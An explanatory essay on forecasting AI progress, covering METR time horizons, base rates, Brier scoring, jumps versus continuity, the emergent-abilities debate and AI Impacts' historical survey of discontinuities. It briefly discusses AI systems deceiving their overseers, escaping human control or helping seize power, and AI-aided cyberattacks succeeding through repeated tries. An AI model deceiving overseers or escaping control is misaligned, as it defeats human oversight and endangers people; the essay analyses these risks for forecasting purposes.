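# Forecasting AI: base rates and the choice between expecting continuity and expecting a radical break

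## The question and the basic tools of forecasting

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what effect on the world. Forecasters extrapolate measured trends, look for comparable episodes in the history of technology, survey experts and write scenarios. They disagree most about whether development will be continuous. Some expect AI to keep developing much as it has, or much as earlier technologies did, while others expect a break, meaning a lasting departure from the earlier trend. A break could be a sudden jump in ability or a change in the growth rate, for instance because AI speeds up AI research.

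### One question about 2030

A forecaster might ask whether, before the end of 2030, an AI system will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a full working year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays experienced professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

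The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, puts the best models' horizon at about one human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow fiftyfold, or a little under six doublings, for the answer to be yes.

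A no-change forecast assumes the horizon stays where it is, so the answer is no. The answer is yes if the horizon keeps growing at its past rate, as a trend forecast assumes, but the date depends on which past period the forecaster uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster who expects research feedback to double the current pace also says yes, but with an earlier date. The table shows each rate compounded from a horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026.

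| Forecast | Doubling time | Arrival of year-long tasks | Horizon at the end of 2030, in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | never | 1 week |
| Trend since 2019 | 196 days | end of 2029 | 4 years |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | late 2028 | 57 years |
| Trend reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | mid-2028 | about 270 years |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | spring 2028 | about 2,400 years |
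| Break: current pace doubles at once | 1.8 months | autumn 2027 | off any usable scale |

People use "continuity" for both the no-change forecast and the trend forecast, which causes a lot of confusion. The two give opposite answers about the year-long task, whereas the current-trend and break forecasts give the same answer, with dates about ten months apart. Rejecting a break therefore doesn't mean expecting little change. Growth can also break downward, if the horizon reaches a ceiling (a level at which it flattens out) below 2,000 hours. In that case, the no-change forecast would be right about 2030, but for the wrong reason.

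The last column is doubtful because METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people could not easily split up and do in parallel, and nobody does a single 270-year task. If the trend continues, METR's measure will no longer be very informative well before 2030.

The AI company Anthropic uses the doubled pace in the bottom row as a threshold in its safety policy, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If so, the 3.6-month figure may already include some of the speed-up, and the distinction between "trend" and "break" is less clear than it looks in the table.

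### Beliefs, base rates and the outside view

Almost everyone should answer the question with a probability rather than a plain yes or no. The probability here is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because 2030 happens only once. A forecaster who puts 70% on yes considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is yes.

To forecast a quantity, a forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as around 15 hours and her 80th as around 40 hours. The 80th percentile means she saw a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours.

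A forecaster often starts with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For the 2030 question, one forecaster might collect technologies whose performance grew exponentially for seven years and count how many kept growing that way for another four. Another might collect past predictions that machines would soon do a given kind of skilled work and count how many came true on time. The two would probably get different base rates, and calculating those rates doesn't show which reference class is better.

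The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this way of thinking its modern form in the 1970s, and Kahneman later illustrated it with a mistake of his own. He was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision-making, and the members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he guessed two years along with everyone else. The book took eight years. The members had taken the inside view, which means they forecast from the details of their own case, such as their chapters and their pace. The outside view is a forecast from comparable cases, like those the expert recalled.

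People on either side of the dispute about AI can take the inside view or the outside view. For example, someone who argues that automated research will cause runaway growth is taking the inside view, and so is someone who argues that liability rules will make hospitals slow to adopt AI.

### Changing one's mind and keeping score

The probability that a forecaster holds before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior. Bayes' rule says how far the evidence should move it, and the rule is simplest in odds:

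*odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a car will not start, and its owner gives odds of 1:3 (25%) that the battery is flat. She tries the headlights and they are dim. Say dim lights occur in 90% of flat-battery cases and in 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 9:3 (75%). If dim lights were equally common either way, the ratio would be 1 and she would learn nothing from them.

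That last case matters for AI. Suppose a forecaster who expected no change gave a 5% chance to the horizon METR found in November, while those who expected the trend to continue and those who expected a later break each gave it 60%. The result favors each of the other two views over no change by 12 to 1, but it doesn't help us choose between the trend and the later break, even if the chart looks striking.

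Scoring a forecaster takes many forecasts. She is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

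The score also gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*.

The Brier score is poor at distinguishing between forecasts of rare events. If one forecaster gives a radical break a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%, a tenfold difference, their scores differ by only about 0.0001 in each year without a break. Even decades without one would hardly separate the two forecasters' scores.

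A single result is weak evidence about how well calibrated Cotra's forecast was. A work week was at about her 80th percentile, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five land above that level. The comparison is also rough because METR has since changed its tasks. Repeated misses in the same direction would be more worrying, and the "again" in her title suggests that she sees such a pattern.

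### The main positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, hold that AI is a normal general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them. Each step has its own limits on speed, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades, and they reject scenarios of sudden takeoff. Their view concerns AI's effects on society much more than METR's chart. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, while human and organisational change determines how fast everything downstream happens. A person could therefore share their view and still answer yes to the question about the year-long task.

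Others expect growth that is smooth but becomes very fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that people already use profitably. He therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any in modern economic history. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, expect the acceleration to take much less time and to have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. Their title names the year they thought most likely, but their median dates were later. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by late 2025 three of them had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything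 people do as well as the best humans, at lower cost.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sharp jump. He argues that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also points to nuclear reactors, where a reaction that was dying out starts to grow without limit once the average number of further fissions triggered by each fission rises from just below one to just above it. On this view, the consequences of AI could jump even if the inputs rise smoothly, and there might not be years of visibly booming output beforehand as a warning. A smooth METR chart would then be weak evidence of safety, since it could look the same right up to the jump.

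Near-term evidence does little to show which of these camps is right. In July 2025, people from both the AI 2027 and normal-technology groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. Asterisk reports that they found none. They disagree greatly about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that matches top humans at nearly everything is built and deployed within the decade.

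### Why the evidence is thin

Because there is only one case, nobody can look up how often civilisations that automated their own research went on to progress faster. Every reference class is therefore an analogy. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to forecasting the course of a third world war, except that AI departs even further from past cases.

The record is also short. METR's series starts in 2019, and the table above shows how much depends on the starting year. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible mistakes in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is about four months of progress at the current pace, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.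 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out a more serious problem, which is that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed that easier range after early 2023, which may partly explain why recent doubling times are shorter.

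Researchers also disagree about where AI's abilities end. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike much valuable work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons, which he infers from general benchmark scores, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

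How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so at the current pace messy work would follow the same curve as tidy work, a year and a half behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields at very different absolute levels, which gives this reading some support. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, the trend in checkable tasks is a poor guide to other work, and a forecaster could forecast the year-long software task correctly and still be badly wrong about the world of 2030.

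## What counts as continuity, a jump or emergence

Continuity is a property of a measurement, though people often talk about it as a property of a technology. The same development can be smooth on one metric and abrupt on another. It can look smooth when checked once a year and jerky when checked every week, and it may seem gradual to its engineers but surprise everyone else.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which pulls the seeds out of cotton, shows how the choice of metric affects what counts as a jump. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for clues about AI in the history of technology, lists several ways to measure progress in ginning, including the cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton each worker cleans in a day, the number of injuries and the number of gins in use. A better gin can immediately multiply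 the cotton cleaned per minute, but the number of gins in use can grow only as fast as workshops build them.

AI improves in steps because developers release models one at a time, so whether its progress looks continuous depends on the time scale. If a company releases a model every two months and METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each release raises the horizon by nearly half. A government planning a year ahead can treat that as smooth progress, but a tester who wants to know whether safety results from the previous model still apply may not be able to.

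Safety researchers care whether AI abilities improve gradually or jump because gradual progress produces systems of intermediate ability. If AI's ability to deceive its overseers improves in small steps, testers will probably catch a clumsy deceiver before they face a skilled one. If the ability arrives in one large step, the first deceptive system they face may already be too skilled for them to catch.

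### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how long progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain:

*size of jump = gain ÷ earlier yearly progress − years since the last data point*

In AI Impacts' worked example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust only if the earlier data formed a clear trend.

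The size of the jump depends on the curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. If she treats the growth in the example as exponential, at a third of a percent a year, the same invention is a jump of 81 years. AI Impacts leaves this choice to judgement. Its rule also doesn't count catching up as a jump, so if a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the jump is zero.

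A metric that starts from zero has no earlier rate of progress to compare a jump with. The first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, so AI Impacts sets these cases aside. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that this doesn't exclude the wholly new abilities some people fear from AI, because an important new ability should also move some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.) This argument is reasonable for technologies that people sell, but weaker for an ability that its owner hides or doesn't yet use.

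Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a very high bar in a fast-moving field. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years of progress on METR's chart is 33 doublings, a factor of about ten billion. If a company multiplied the time horizon by ten overnight, from one work week to ten, the jump would equal only one year of progress. A forecaster who rules out "substantial" jumps in AI Impacts' sense therefore rules out only extremely large ones.

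If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting feedback loop could cause a break without any jump, by changing the growth rate. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but thinks it could look much like one if growth sped up enough. Its researchers start a new, steeper trend after two unexpectedly fast results in a row, so their method would soon stop detecting the change. People who count only jumps can therefore miss the break that many forecasters worry about most.

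### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's forecast that world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one also serves as a test. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he counts AI's takeoff, its rise from a small influence to an overwhelming one, as slow if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Even a "slow" takeoff would mean the world economy growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently.

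The test measures how much warning the economy gives, not how smoothly it grows. Suppose output follows a smooth curve on which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is a quarter. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first four-year doubling ends two years before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. If each takes a fifth as long, the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so takeoff is fast even though the curve is smooth.

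AI Impacts looked for past cases that would count as fast and found two. World output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, though it had never before doubled within 24,000 years. Estimates for such early periods are rough. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this test, which shows how extreme a fast takeoff would be.

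World output is a poor measure of some effects of AI that people worry about. If output is measured with a fixed basket of goods, making half of the basket almost free only about doubles measured output, however capable the AI is. An AI system could also escape human control, or help a small group seize power, before measured growth changed.

### Smoothness, speed and size of effect

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates continuity from speed, because a fast takeoff can follow a predictable pattern and a slow one can contain surprises. It treats continuity as a matter of how surprising progress is, but smooth progress can still surprise people if it flattens at a ceiling nobody foresaw, and a jump can be predictable. For example, a town's electricity supply can jump when a new power station opens on a date known years in advance.

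In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares gradual AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but nobody would want to ski down. He is describing Tom Davidson's forecast that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Alexander also points out that "slow" is misleading. If a gradual path and a sudden one reach human-level AI on the same date, AI is more capable on the gradual path at every moment until then, so people feel the effects sooner.

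The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, holds that continuous progress can be radical. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the group expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, leading within about a decade to superintelligence and perhaps to swarms of solar collectors around the sun. A few months earlier, its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted "a profound jump in capabilities". The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to week-to-week change seen from inside a company and the second to year-to-year change seen from outside. The group's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor would then be mostly about the speed and size of AI's effects rather than whether progress is smooth.

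Abrupt changes with almost no effect are easy to find. AI Impacts gives the example of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which rose suddenly when her household found the cheapest shop.

### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence adds surprise at what appears when moving from one level or size to another. Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In a standard version from David Chalmers, a fact about a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows in principle from the rules for the parts but is unexpected given those rules. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence.

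Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off, has many examples of the weak kind. Whether a square is on at the next step depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rule contains nothing about movement, yet a five-square pattern called the glider travels diagonally across the grid forever. Few people would guess the glider from reading the rule, but anyone can derive it by running the rule.

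Forecasters need only the concept of weak emergence. A trained AI model calculates its answers from its weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can find out what it will do. But a forecaster wants to know before the model is trained, when she has only smaller or earlier models to go on. For her, an ability is emergent if she could not foresee it from those models. Emergence therefore depends on her methods. If a better way to extrapolate lets her foresee the ability, it is no longer emergent, even though the model has not changed.

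Complexity scientists use "emergence" in another sense, to mean that a system of many parts has new higher-level properties that a theory with far fewer variables can describe (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). The temperature of a gas is emergent in this sense because one number replaces the motions of countless molecules. An emergent property doesn't have to appear suddenly or surprise anyone.

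### The dispute over emergent abilities

The AI dispute began with a simpler definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On their charts, performance stays close to random guessing as models grow and then rises steeply. GPT-3 models scored almost zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On MMLU, a broad exam, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

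The largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was to blame. Google's PaLM, a much larger model without any major change of design, later passed. A forecast of no change based on the flat results up to GPT-3's size would therefore have been wrong.

Wei and colleagues also saw a possible flaw in such charts. If a test gives credit only for a perfect final answer, steady improvement in the intermediate steps may not show. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this into a full explanation in 2023. If a task has *L* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

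*chance of getting the whole task right = p^L*

The table applies this to a ten-step task scored all or nothing.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds an average of three correct steps per task and 11 points to its score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only one and a half correct steps but 49 points. A small test makes the rise look even sharper. With 100 tasks, a model at 0.5 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can't do any of the steps.

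A forecaster who tracks the error rate on individual steps can predict the rise. If the per-step error rate starts at 50% and halves every year, success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 6%, 26% and then 52% over three years. Halving the error rate also roughly doubles the length, in steps, of the tasks the model completes half the time. This may be one reason METR's time horizon, which is calculated from all-or-nothing scores, has grown fairly steadily.

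Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent, but their formula reproduced the shape of the published curves. They then gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers scored whole answers, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong symbols in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

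Wei and colleagues had already objected to this kind of explanation because abilities also seem to emerge on multiple-choice questions, which have no long chain of steps to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple choice has its own threshold, since a model gets full marks as soon as the right option becomes its most probable one. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which rewards partial confidence in the right answer, the sudden gains disappeared. They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities came from the analysis, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

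### What later experiments found

Later work found abrupt changes that remain even with a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at many points in their training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer all began to improve once training loss, the model's error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. Forecasters could then watch for that level, but the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models that predict text equally well can still differ greatly in what they can do.

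Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance differences between training runs explain much of the disagreement. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size could therefore see either gradual improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

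The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They also found a real threshold, since no single-layer model, however wide, could do the longer sums. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. They saw a similar split when they partly reset a language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Many of the failures came from not learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much less impressive ability than knowledge of law or history.

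In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the change, that copy gained most of the ability early. Larger models learned the task sooner and more reliably, but the timing still varied with the random seed.

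*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on continuous internal measures, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about most of the abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, though models do seem to learn some individual skills abruptly. However, the newer experiments used small models. PaLM was already over a thousand times larger than the largest model Baherwani and colleagues studied, and training dozens of copies at that size would cost too much.

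If the pattern does hold for large models, a forecaster can expect the average score on a benchmark of hundreds of skills to rise steadily, even if a model learns each skill in a single step, because the steps come at different times. It is harder to predict whether the next model will have a particular skill. A company that trains its largest model once gets one draw from the distribution, so the sensible forecast is a probability, such as a 30% chance that this model will have the skill.

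### When all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure

A smoother metric makes forecasting easier, but it may not measure what people need. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds. A traveller who asks for a flight to Paris gets no value from one to London, even if every other detail of the booking is correct. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology writers use this example in Asterisk, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book flights reliably at the end of 2029. The last column of the table is the right measure for this kind of work. The middle column is closer for a rough translation that a person will correct anyway, since eight good sentences out of ten save most of the labour.

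How accurate an AI has to be also depends on how many times it can try. Suppose a computer attack takes ten steps and the attacker's AI gets each one right 80% of the time. One attempt works 11% of the time, but 20 independent attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one works. If failed attempts do the attacker no harm, the AI becomes dangerous at a level of accuracy too low to be useful to a travel agency. A forecaster therefore does best to extrapolate the smooth metric, then work out separately how accurate the AI has to be for each use and how many tries it gets.

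### Nuclear weapons, AlphaGo and the view from outside

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a jump, and Christiano accepts them as the biggest exception to his argument that a cruder version usually comes first. The Hiroshima bomb released over 3,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, an enormous jump on that metric. Deaths per air raid jumped little or not at all, because nearly 300 bombers had killed about as many people in Tokyo with incendiaries in March 1945. World output did not jump either. How sudden the bomb seemed also depended on the observer. Physicists had known about fission since 1939, and those inside the Manhattan Project spent years working towards the bomb, but most of the world first heard of it on the day Hiroshima was destroyed.

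AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and one of the world's best players 4–1 in 2016. Many experts had thought this was about a decade away. AI Impacts defines a jump by comparison with the measured trend, not with expert expectations, so their surprise doesn't establish a ten-year jump. AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than earlier Go programs, so the advance looks smaller when plotted against computing power than against time. Its direct effect on the economy was negligible. AI Impacts also argues that a metric can easily jump if hardly anyone had been trying to improve it. It raises this doubt about the claim that AlphaZero, a later system that mastered several games, was a jump in how well a single system can play different games.

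Most people see AI systems only once they are released. Suppose a company's best system doubles its time horizon every 3.6 months and the company releases one model a year. Customers see a tenfold increase with each release, but by AI Impacts' rule this is not a jump, because each increase is one year's progress after one year. Now suppose that AI speeds up the company's research, so that the horizon doubles every 1.8 months, and the company keeps this secret until its next release. The new model's horizon is a hundred times as long as the last one's, which is two years' progress at the old rate. Outsiders therefore measure a jump of one year, although the company's engineers saw faster growth without a jump.

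The *AI 2027* and normal-technology authors agree in Asterisk that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and they want companies to publish trends in what their systems can do. Monthly figures would let outsiders in this example notice the faster growth within a few months instead of at the end of the year.

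## How often technologies have made sudden jumps

A forecaster who wants a prior for sudden jumps in AI can start by counting the jumps in other technologies, leaving aside whether AI belongs with them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) attempted such a count. Its main authors, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, kept expanding it until 2020.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

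AI Impacts (2019) started with advances that somebody already suspected of being sudden. It collected around ninety suggestions, many of them through Facebook, Quora, private conversations and a bounty. For each advance, it looked for something measurable, such as the speed of a ship or the price of a book, and for historical data on that measure. It left out many of the suggestions because it couldn't find any data.

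The researchers measured each advance by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, which they recalculated at every data point. If a flat trend had become steeper, they had to decide whether to treat it as one exponential or two straight lines.

They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, with these results:

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
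|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of earlier progress | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

The 88 jumps in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, came from only 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Ten of the events caused robust jumps of more than a century, and another five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The other 48 departed from trends that were too short, noisy or patchy for the departure to mean much. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if closer checking added or removed more than three robust events.

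### The ten largest clear cases

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | The same | about 1,300 |
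| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

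The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving much more quickly, but they couldn't compete with ships on the route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919 at around four times the average speed of the fastest liner. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Sixteen years of improvement in aeroplane speed therefore entered the record of crossing speeds all at once.

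The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Anyone who had plotted rocket speeds alongside aeroplane speeds could have seen that rockets were catching up, and predicted that the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would jump once they had the range. This is a reason for forecasters to track technologies that are still well below the record but improving faster than the leader.

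The first transatlantic telegraph cable was an enormous jump, but only in the speed of sending short messages. The fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, while the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship was still faster. The cable also failed after about a month, and it took another eight years to get a second one working.

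The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it compared the ship with British warships and found that it was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. However, warship sizes fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a fixed date, here in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Similarly, if AI progress had already been accelerating, a forecaster who expected the acceleration would measure a much smaller jump than one who extended an exponential. The ship also shows that accelerating trends can stop, because nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

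### Where the jumps occurred

Jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI shouldn't assume that progress will return to its old pace.

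AI Impacts found jumps more often in product features, which are good to have but aren't the main point of a product, than in measures of how well the product does its job. The 16 trends in features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends in product performance had only two jumps between them, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. A jump in a narrow AI ability therefore has more precedents than a jump in overall usefulness, although six trends is a small sample.

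Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which had just two years of earlier data.

### From a count to a probability

The 32% in the results table is the share of trends that had a large, robust jump at some point in their recorded history, but a forecaster usually needs the chance of such a jump within a given period. AI Impacts gives an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. Pooling the years of all the trends instead of averaging across trends lowers the rate to around 0.02% a year, because a few trends include thousands of years with poor data.

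A forecaster could also count data points instead of years. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If six AI models a year set a record on some benchmark, the chance of such a jump would be about 8% a year, eighty times the calendar rate of 0.1%. This is surely too high for a jump worth a century of earlier progress, since many of the historical data points were years or decades apart. But the calendar rate may be too low for a technology that makes a lot of progress in a year. By AI Impacts' count, large, robust jumps made up an average of 14% of the progress in a trend, so they are less negligible than the 0.1% rate suggests.

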